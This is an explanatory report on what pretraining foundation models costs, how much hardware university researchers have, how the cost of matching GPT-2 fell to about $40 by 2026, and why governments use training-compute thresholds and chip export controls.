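# Falling pretraining costs, who can train foundation models, and what this means for compute governance

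## What does pretraining cost, and why do governments count the computation?

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or sorting medical scans. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text, images or sound. It runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. The chip time for one pretraining run costs from a few thousand dollars to hundreds of millions, depending on the size of the model and the amount of data.

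Matching an existing result gets cheaper every year, because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better methods and data reduce how much computation is needed, but training a frontier model, one more capable than any before it, has become more expensive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while price performance, the computation that a dollar buys, doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more. Governments have begun to write rules that depend on how much computation a developer uses, and both trends affect whether those rules keep working.

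### Learning without labels

Many older AI systems learned from examples labelled by people. For instance, a person labelled photographs of cats, and the system learned to predict the labels. Most pretraining today uses self-supervised learning, which does not need human labels. The developer hides part of the data and trains the model to predict it, or trains the model to match two views of the same item.

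Text is the simplest case. Given the words "The ship left the harbour at", a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program looks up the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. Over a text of D tokens, training lowers the average loss

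loss = −(1/D) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

which is small when the model gives high probability to what people really wrote. Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, used a variant in which the hidden words sat in the middle of the passage and the model could use the words on both sides.

One way to train an image model is to cut a picture into small square patches, hide some of them and have the model fill them in. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, a report on a large image model from Meta, compare this to how BERT learns by predicting hidden words. Their own model mainly uses a second approach, in which two networks, a student and a teacher, each receive a different view of the same image (*Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"*, 2025). The student learns to produce the same output as the teacher, so a close crop of a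 dog's head and a wide shot of the whole dog end up with similar descriptions.

Pretraining works much the same way for speech as for text. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) hid stretches of encoded audio and trained a model to pick out the true content from among false candidates. They pretrained it on 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings, about six years of sound, and then fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. It got 4.8% of words wrong on the clean recordings of a standard test and 8.2% on the harder ones.

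In self-supervised training, the money goes into processing data. Transcribing ten minutes of audio costs almost nothing, while processing six years of it costs a good deal. When people must label every example, their working time limits the size of the dataset. Without labels, a developer can keep adding data for as long as it can pay to run the data through the model. Someone still has to collect and filter the data, and Siméoni and colleagues list selecting useful images from unlabelled collections among the difficulties of training at scale. But the largest expense in a big run is usually chip time.

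### From model size to dollars

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

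For most language models a short rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model takes two, roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP.

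The rule has known gaps. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count. Very long passages also require computation that the rule leaves out. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, though, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% below a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

Getting from operations to money takes two more steps:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

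cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Wall-clock time is how long the run takes from start to finish. The image model in *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) trained for 180 hours, or seven and a half days, on 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which comes to about 5,760 GPU-hours. With 64 GPUs, the same run would have taken roughly half as long and used about the same number of GPU-hours.

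Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, each chip completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 7 million GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $21 million. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish it in 29 days.

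A run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much, about $210 million. On the same 10,000 chips it would take almost ten months. Large runs usually take two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so in practice a developer would use a bigger cluster. With 100,000 H100s, as many as Elon Musk's company xAI had installed at one site by July 2024, the time falls back to 29 days if utilisation stays the same.

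| Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP at $3 an hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0 million | $42 million | $421 million |
| 40% | 7.0 million | $21 million | $211 million |
| 60% | 4.7 million | $14 million | $140 million |

The hourly rental price is less certain than the physical quantities in the estimate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the price was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. At those prices, the 10^25 run would cost $19 million and $25 million respectively.

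*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives lower estimates of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. These assume a price of $1.80 per GPU-hour, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. At that price, $7 million buys 3.9 million GPU-hours, enough for 10^25 FLOP only if the chips run at more than 70% of their 16-bit peak. Using 8-bit arithmetic could make the $7 million figure achievable, because it roughly doubles an H100's peak speed. So $21 million is a reasonable central estimate for the H100, though a skilled team could spend much less.

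### The final run and the whole project

All these sums cover only one successful run. They leave out failed runs, earlier experiments, staff, and collecting and cleaning data.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives a detailed breakdown for a mid-sized language model. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, or about 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six. The phase took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, for a total of about 977,000 GPU-hours. These figures imply a utilisation of about 30%, well within the usual range.

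But the cluster was in use for longer than that, about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. The published cost of $2.75 million counts all 1,024 chips for the entire period at $2 an hour. The extra time went on later training stages, evaluation, and at least one day lost to instability during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). After the first release, the team spent another 21 days on 224 GPUs producing an improved version. Even the $2.75 million covers only a sequence of runs that mostly worked, not the research that led up to them.

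That research can use far more computation than the final run. DINOv3's final pretraining run took 61,440 H100 GPU-hours, about $184,000 at $3 an hour. The whole project used roughly 9 million GPU-hours, nearly 150 times as many, and more than the 10^25 FLOP run in the worked example. The smaller image model trained in 5,760 GPU-hours, but its whole project used 3.75 million, about 650 times as many. Image research may be an extreme case, since one project trains many models and tests many ideas. Public debate often confuses the cost of the final run with the cost of the whole project. Repeating a published recipe would cost a second team close to the price of the final run, while finding that recipe cost the first team something nearer the project total, which still omits salaries.

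The best-known confusion of this kind concerns DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a reported training cost of \$5.576 million. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this figure excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. This technique, called distillation, needs far less computation than learning the same skills from scratch, but someone must first pay to train the stronger model.

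Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the computation a developer spends on a project, including discarded branches and teacher models, because a narrow count gives developers a reason to move work into whatever category is exempt. They would exempt freely available resources from other developers and work that serves only to reduce risks to society. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer need not count exploratory research, failed experiments whose results it discards, or the training of a teacher model used in distillation. It must count the computation behind synthetic data that it keeps private, including samples it generates and then rejects. The Commission's version is easier to apply, but it would leave the training of DeepSeek-R1 out of V3's total, which is the omission Casper and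 colleagues object to.

### Why computation became the thing to regulate

A government that wants to oversee powerful AI models has to decide which models those are, preferably before anyone releases them. Computation is attractive for this purpose first of all because it goes together with capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and its loss. In the simplest form

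loss ≈ a × (training compute)^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same proportion. Practical abilities follow less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic at all, and performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each link is imperfect, and they call compute only a very crude proxy for risk at the end of it.

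They defend it because the alternatives are harder to use. Dangerous capabilities can be tested only once a model is finished, whereas a developer knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before training starts and can multiply them to estimate the compute. Training compute also combines model size and data in one number, so regulators don't have to set a limit for each. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, a modest demand when models' compute differs by factors of ten or a hundred. A company that rents out chips can check the GPU-hours against its own records without seeing the developer's code or data. High compute also implies high cost, and a developer able to spend \$21 million on one run can probably afford to test the resulting model, while most university groups never spend close to that amount.

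Computation also appeals to governments because it requires physical chips. Sastry and colleagues contrast it with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are public. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and is hard to hide. Only a few companies can design and manufacture such chips or supply the machines that make them. This gives governments two different ways to use computation.

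The first is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Developers estimate their own totals, and those above the threshold may still train the model but must take on duties such as notifying the authorities and evaluating it. Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds only as a first filter to bring models to the regulator's attention, with closer study of each model determining which safeguards it needs.

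Access controls intervene earlier, through rules on who may buy advanced chips or rent large amounts of computing. United States restrictions on chip exports to China are the leading example. Such controls rely on two properties of chips: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same hour of its time. Published ideas lack these properties, and Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. An access control need not refer to any particular model. It limits the number and speed of the chips an actor can use, so a developer with fewer chips can partly compensate by training for longer. With 1,000 H100s instead of 10,000, a developer could still complete the 10^25 FLOP run in about 290 days, if the model fits and utilisation stays at 40%.

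## How long does pretraining take on the hardware a university has?

Few university groups can get 100 H100s for a single job. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University (2024) asked academic researchers which GPUs they could use and measured how long it would take to pretrain well-known models on them. They tested nine language and image models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Other developers had already trained all nine, so the results show how long it would take to match an older model, not to reach the frontier.

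### What researchers could use in 2024

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore defined academic hardware as one to eight GPUs, usually for days and sometimes for weeks. The common GPUs were Nvidia's RTX 3090, A6000 and A100, and only 10% of respondents had access to the newer H100.

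Cloud computing did little to fill the gap, because 85% of respondents had no budget for it. Buying a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, so universities have a financial reason to own their machines. But researchers who share machines may have to wait for them. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another reported much longer waits during deadlines. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster could not run one job across several machines.

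Access also varied widely between institutions. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had one desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or lower out of five. Only 17% said they pretrained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

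The team found its respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. The sample is small and self-selected, and people who were short of GPUs may have been keener to answer.

### Timing a run without finishing it

Running every model to the end on every machine would have taken years, so Khandelwal and colleagues timed a small part of each run. Training consists of many nearly identical steps. In each one the model processes a batch of examples and then updates its parameters once. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters from a family built for research, went through 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in all. Since the steps are alike, a few are enough for an estimate:

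training time ≈ time per step × number of steps

The benchmark program first finds the largest batch that fits in the GPU's memory. If this is smaller than the batch in the original recipe, the program processes the original batch in pieces and combines the results before updating the parameters, which gives the same update. After a warm-up, it times three passes through the model and three updates, then scales up these times to estimate how long the full run would take. The model, the batch size and the number of steps all match the original recipe. Khandelwal and colleagues ruled out shortcuts that change the model or the data, although these can save much more computation.

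Within these limits, the team looked for the fastest way to run each model. Some methods cost the user nothing, so the benchmark always applies them where the software allows:

- Compilation translates the model's program into code optimised for the GPU.
- Custom kernels are hand-written GPU routines that replace slower standard ones for particular layers of the model.

The team also let the GPUs round 32-bit numbers during multiplication. Other methods save memory but normally cost time:

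- Activation checkpointing discards some intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them.
- Sharding divides the parameters, and the data needed to update them, among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each.
- Offloading moves some of this material to the computer's main memory, which is slower to reach.

The memory-saving methods can be combined in up to 22 ways. Khandelwal and colleagues tested nearly 3,000 configurations, using about 2,000 GPU-hours. Saving memory often made training faster because it left room for larger batches. In some settings, the right combination cut training time by as much as 71%. But for the Pythia models on several GPUs, the median combination was 1.7 times slower than using no memory-saving methods and 2.3 times slower than the best combination.

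### 41 days or 18?

Pretraining Pythia-1B on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings. Its developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Across all the models, pretraining with the best settings on eight A100s needed about a third of the GPU-days that the original developers reported. That average overstates the gain from software, since some of the original runs used older chips.

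Tuning made training for the Pythia family 4.3 times faster on average than it was under the default settings. With more than one GPU, 9 of the 20 pairings of a Pythia model with a GPU type failed under the default settings, but all 20 worked after tuning.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated training time by dividing a model's training compute by the peak speed in the chip's specifications. The times measured under default settings were about six times as long as these estimates, because the estimates assume 100% utilisation.

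The tuned times look too optimistic for the same reason. Khandelwal and colleagues put Pythia-1B's training compute at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP and the A100's peak speed at 310 × 10^12 FLOP/s. One A100 running at peak speed without a pause would need 71 days. The benchmark gives 72 days, which implies a utilisation of about 98%, whereas language model training usually achieves 20% to 60%. For two RTX 3090s the benchmark gives 108 days, but they would need 155 even at their listed peak speed.

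The rule of six gives almost the same compute total (6 × 1 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 1.8 × 10^21), so it is more likely that the extrapolated times are too short. The implied utilisation for the other Pythia models on eight A100s is lower but still high, at 60% to 80%. A group planning to train Pythia-1B on four A100s would be wiser to allow 30 to 44 days, which corresponds to a utilisation of 60% to 40%.

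### More GPUs, faster GPUs and more memory

Even if the absolute times are too short, the benchmark helps separate three things that people often confuse when discussing better hardware.

The number of GPUs mainly affects wall-clock time. Pythia-1B takes 72 days on one A100, 36 on two, 18 on four and 9 on eight. The total stays at 72 GPU-days, but this depends on fast connections between the GPUs. The A100 machine linked all eight GPUs to one another. The A6000 machine had direct links only between pairs, and its total rose from 152 GPU-days with one GPU to 176 with eight.

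A faster chip reduces both wall-clock time and GPU-days, as a comparison of eight-GPU machines shows:

| GPU | Intended for | Memory per GPU | Price per GPU, September 2024 | Pythia-1B on eight GPUs | Pythia-6.9B on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Desktops | 24 GB | $1,300 | 30 days | 1,250 days |
| A6000 | Workstations | 48 GB | $4,800 | 22 days | 264 days |
| A100 | Data centres | 80 GB | $19,000 | 9 days | 77 days |
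| H100 | Data centres | 80 GB | $30,000 | 4 days | 32 days |

The RTX 3090, A6000 and A100 were designed for different kinds of computer but all belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, so only the step from the A100 to the H100 is a change of generation. The A100 and H100 in the benchmark also had the same amount of memory, which makes them the cleanest comparison. Training Pythia-1B on a single chip takes 72 days with an A100 and 34 with an H100, so one generation roughly halved the training time.

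Memory determines which models a machine can train in a reasonable time. During training, a GPU must hold the parameters, the gradients (which show how to change each parameter) and the optimiser's running averages. These take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup, or 110 GB for Pythia-6.9B. That is more than any of the four GPUs can hold, and none could train the model alone, even with offloading. Eight RTX 3090s together have 192 GB, but this leaves little room for the batch, and the GPUs must constantly exchange data over slow connections.

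Pythia-6.9B would take 1,250 days to pretrain on eight RTX 3090s, about 39 times as long as on eight H100s. Pythia-1B would take only about 7.5 times as long. The ratio of the chips' peak speeds is the same for both models, so most of the larger model's additional slowdown probably comes from memory and the connections between GPUs. On two RTX 3090s, the larger model would take nearly 20 years.

For models this large, extra GPUs also help by adding memory. Pythia-6.9B takes 488 days to train on two A100s and 77 on eight, so training is more than six times faster with four times as many chips. Once a model fits comfortably in memory, adding more brings smaller gains. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) compares the H100 with the H200, which has the same computing cores but larger and faster memory. At a power limit of 700 watts, the H200 processed 34,107 tokens a second in a pretraining test,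 13% more than the H100's 30,271. At low power limits, the H100 was slightly faster.

### Paying with money or with time

The title *$100K or 100 Days* refers to two ways of training Pythia-1B. A machine with four H100s cost about $130,000 in September 2024 and would finish in 8 days. A desktop computer with two second-hand RTX 3090s cost about $4,000 and would take 108 days. There were several options in between:

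| Machine | Purchase price | Time to train Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 108 days |
| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 days |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 days |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 days |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 days |
| 8 A100s | $160,000 | 9 days |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 days |

Each H100 cost more than an A100, but a university that wanted to train this model would have done better to buy fewer H100s than more A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues also spread the purchase price over a five-year life and calculated the share for one run, which was about $600 on H100s and $800 on A100s. By the same method, a run on the two RTX 3090s costs about $250, so the cheapest machine to buy is also the cheapest per run, though the more expensive machines are faster. These figures exclude electricity and staff, and they assume that the machine is never idle. If it is idle half the time,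 the cost per run doubles.

Renting costs more per run but needs no large purchase. Four H100s running for 8 days use 768 GPU-hours, which cost about $2,100 at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. At a more ordinary utilisation of 40%, the run would cost closer to $3,700. Either amount is small for a funded research project but out of reach for the 85% of respondents with no cloud budget.

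Comparing hardware by price alone understates how much a slow machine hampers research, because testing a new training method takes at least two runs, one with the method and one without. Two runs take 16 days on the four H100s and seven months on the two RTX 3090s. Most survey respondents could not keep shared GPUs for anything like seven months, so the cheaper option requires owning the machine.

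Pythia-1B also takes relatively little compute to train. OLMo-1B, a later model of about the same size, was trained on ten times as many tokens, so it would take roughly ten times as long on the same hardware. The main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 977,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would take an eight-GPU machine 14 years. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take the same machine about a century at 40% utilisation.

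### Academic hardware since 2024

Larger studies suggest that the survey was about right on the number of GPUs. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters. Papers about pretraining reported significantly more GPUs than papers about adapting or running finished models.

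The true median may be somewhat higher, since only about one paper in six reported the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors and could compare the author's answer with the published number for 140 papers. In 46% of those cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated.

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences, including papers from companies. Among papers that reported their GPU count, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025. Most of the growth was in setups with three to eight GPUs, and only 11.7% used nine or more in 2025. The median setup in 2025 had a combined peak speed of 1,248 × 10^12 FLOP/s, equal to four A100s. H100s had begun to appear but were not yet the most common chip.

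It is less clear how much the shortage holds researchers back. In a 2023 survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than computing as the limiting factor when they chose projects. Academics and industry researchers differed little in their use of computing or their concerns about it. The two surveys are compatible if researchers mostly choose projects that suit the machines they have. They may feel no shortage in their daily work and still be unable to pretrain a sizeable model.

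*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the capacity of American university clusters grows by about 18% a year, compared with 78% for industry. At those rates, universities double their capacity in a little over four years and companies in about 14 months. Some universities have made large purchases, such as Texas A&M University's $45 million system with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation. Even if all its GPUs worked on one job, that system would need more than a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Universities also have to share their GPUs among many users. Australian institutions had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), so a researcher who takes four GPUs is using the average share of about 11 users.

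Public computing centres help some researchers get around these limits. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on earlier national resources.

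### Newer chips and larger clusters

Nvidia has since replaced the H100's generation of chips with Blackwell. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared Blackwell's B200 chip with the H200. The B200 trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1.55 times as fast, and its 192 GB of memory could hold much larger models.

But software can matter more than the chip. A single B200 would need about 240 days to process Pythia's 300 billion tokens at the speed Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured, 14,363 tokens a second. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a slightly smaller model would take 90 days on the older H100 with default settings and 34 with the best ones. The difference in model size, about 30%, is too small to explain this gap. One team must have used its chips far more efficiently than the other, unless the 34-day figure is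 much too low.

Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, compared the B200 with its successor, the B300, on eight-GPU machines at the University of Chicago's computing centre. The B300 trained one large image model 16% faster, but it trained an older type of image model at a third of the B200's speed and a weather model at about an eighth. On the older image model, the B300 drew less than half of its rated power, a sign that it was often idle between many small operations. Zand and colleagues suspect immature software but could not rule out delays in sending instructions to the chip.

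Khandelwal and colleagues tested only single machines, and newer results show that GPU-days do not stay constant when a job is spread over several. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, companies compete to train a model to a fixed level of quality as quickly as possible. The cloud company Nebius reports in *MLPerf® Training 6.0* that it trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to that level in 72 minutes on one machine with eight B300 GPUs and in 14.4 minutes on eight such machines. Training was only five times as fast with eight times as many GPUs, so it took 60% more GPU-days.

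These times are useful for comparing machines, but they are far shorter than full pretraining because the benchmark stops early. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports reaching the target for Llama 3.1 405B in under ten minutes on 4,096 GPUs, which is less than 700 GPU-hours. The model's full training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would need tens of millions of GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation.

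## How much cheaper is it now to match an older model?

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it takes to repeat an old training recipe exactly. A developer who only wants the old result can also change the model's design, the training method and the data, and these changes save far more than faster GPUs do. Researchers can measure the savings by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed target, such as a test score, over the years.

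The best-documented target is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters.

### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $40

OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 devices, Google's alternative to GPUs. Each device cost $8 an hour to rent, so the run cost about $43,000 (32 × 168 × $8). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, starts from this figure in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026). He took the inputs from a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card (a page documenting the model), so the total is a good estimate but not OpenAI's own accounting.

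In 2024 Karpathy used llm.c, a training program he had written, to match GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672. In January 2026 he matched it again with a newer program, nanochat, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which comes to $73 at $3 per GPU-hour.

In 2024 Karpathy compared the models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. For nanochat he uses CORE, a single score that combines 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and a nanochat run must beat that. The 2019 and 2026 costs are therefore measured against the same CORE score, while the 2024 cost of $672 is only a rough point in between.

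Karpathy also opened a public competition to lower the time further, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* documents the first five records:

| Date | Main change | Hours | GPU-hours or device-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original run | 168 | 5,376 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | llm.c (matched on HellaSwag) | 24 | 192 | $672 |
| 29 January 2026 | First nanochat record | 3.04 | 24.3 | $73 |
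| 2 February 2026 | 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 | 23.3 | $70 |
| 5 February 2026 | Larger batches | 2.76 | 22.1 | $66 |
| 3 March 2026 | New dataset | 2.02 | 16.2 | $48 |
| 9 March 2026 | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 | 14.4 | $43 |
| 14 March 2026 | More changes found by an AI agent | 1.65 | 13.2 | $40 |

The nanochat costs in the table all assume $3 per GPU-hour. They cover only the training steps, not the time spent testing the model or preparing the data.

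*Nanochat*, programmerraja's guide to the code, reports the last record, which still stood in late June according to RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026). At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost about $36. The nanochat project page estimates that the two-hour run would cost about $15 on spot capacity, which cloud companies sell cheaply because they can take it back at short notice.

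A run this small also fits on university hardware. Four A100s, a fairly typical allocation in the 2024 survey, would complete the January run in about 19 hours at 50% utilisation.

A developer can instead keep the budget and train a better model. An earlier nanochat configuration reached a CORE score of 0.310 for about $1,000. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, September 2026) describes an evening project that reached 0.384 for almost the same amount, using eight rented B200s for 43 hours. This result does not belong in the GPT-2 series because it has a different target.

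### Where the 590-fold fall came from

The fall from 2019 to January 2026 has two parts, fewer hours and a lower price per hour:

5,376 device-hours ÷ 24.3 GPU-hours ≈ 221

$8 ÷ $3 ≈ 2.7

Multiplied together, they give a fall in cost of about 590-fold, an average of 2.5-fold a year over seven years. By the March 2026 record, the total fall had reached nearly 1,100-fold.

To see why the hours fell, it helps to count operations. The log of the January run gives 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds, so each of the eight GPUs averaged

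4.33 × 10^19 ÷ (8 × 10,949) ≈ 494 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is 50% of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, within the usual range for language models. Unlike the extrapolated times for Pythia-1B, this figure comes from a completed run.

GPT-2's own training compute is much less certain, because OpenAI never published how many passes the model made through its training text. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach assumes about ten passes, or 100 billion tokens, which gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP by the rule of six. He also cites an estimate of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the research organisation Epoch AI, which assumes twenty passes. A TPU v3 device had a peak speed of about 420 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so OpenAI's utilisation would have been about 11% with ten passes and 24% with twenty.

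With these numbers, the 590-fold fall splits into three factors. The last column shows an independent guess from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

| Source of the saving | If GPT-2 made 10 passes | If GPT-2 made 20 passes | Independent guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| More peak computation per dollar | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Higher utilisation | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Fewer operations | 21 | 44 | 40 |
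| Total | 590 | 590 | 600 |

The hardware factor is the most certain of the three because it depends only on the two chips' specifications and rental prices. The estimates of the other two depend on each other. If training GPT-2 took more operations than Gundlach assumes, OpenAI's devices must have been better utilised, and less of the saving comes from improved utilisation.

The independent guess divides the factor of 40 into a factor of 5 from better learning methods and a factor of 8 from better data. It comes from a quickly written post by someone who disclaims expertise in the subject. The overall split agrees well with the twenty-pass column, but nothing in the nanochat log can confirm the division between methods and data.

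Gundlach makes a similar calculation for 2019 to 2024. He attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware, 3 to fewer operations, and the remaining 2.25 to utilisation and other software gains. But he uses the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, while Karpathy's 2024 run used 16-bit arithmetic. With the 16-bit peak, the hardware factor drops to about 5.5 and the remainder rises to 4.5, the same as the utilisation factor in the ten-pass column.

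On either assumption about GPT-2, needing fewer operations saved more than cheaper hardware did.

### What changed in the recipe

Nanochat trains a transformer, the same general type of network as GPT-2. Karpathy began with a plain version and changed almost every part of it, borrowing many ideas from the NanoGPT speedrun, an older competition to train a smaller model. Four kinds of change matter most.

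The first is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates of the parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's update separately. Muon, which a speedrun contributor invented in 2024, treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. It keeps a running average M of recent gradients, which mathematicians can write as

M = U S Vᵀ

where U and Vᵀ hold directions and S holds their strengths. In a raw update a few strong directions dominate and the model learns little from the rest. Muon drops S and updates the parameters with approximately U Vᵀ, so every direction counts about equally. An exact calculation would be slow, so the program approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. In nanochat, Muon handles the large matrices and AdamW handles everything else.

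Attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones, also became faster. A simple program writes a score for every pair of tokens to the GPU's main memory and then reads the scores back. FlashAttention, a custom kernel, computes the same result with much less waiting by processing the pairs in small blocks that fit in faster memory next to the arithmetic units. Karpathy also reduced the amount of computation by letting tokens in three of every four layers of the January model look back at most 1,024 tokens instead of the full 2,048.

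Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed, cut the record time by only 4%. Only part of the program can use 8-bit numbers, and rounding makes each training step slightly less effective.

The largest single improvement on the leaderboard came with a change of training data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to. Nanochat's first records used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. Karpathy tried several replacements without success before another contributor, ddudek, suggested Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset. With ClimbMix, the training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Karpathy also switched to a slightly smaller model in the same record, so the 27% reduction may not be entirely due to the data.

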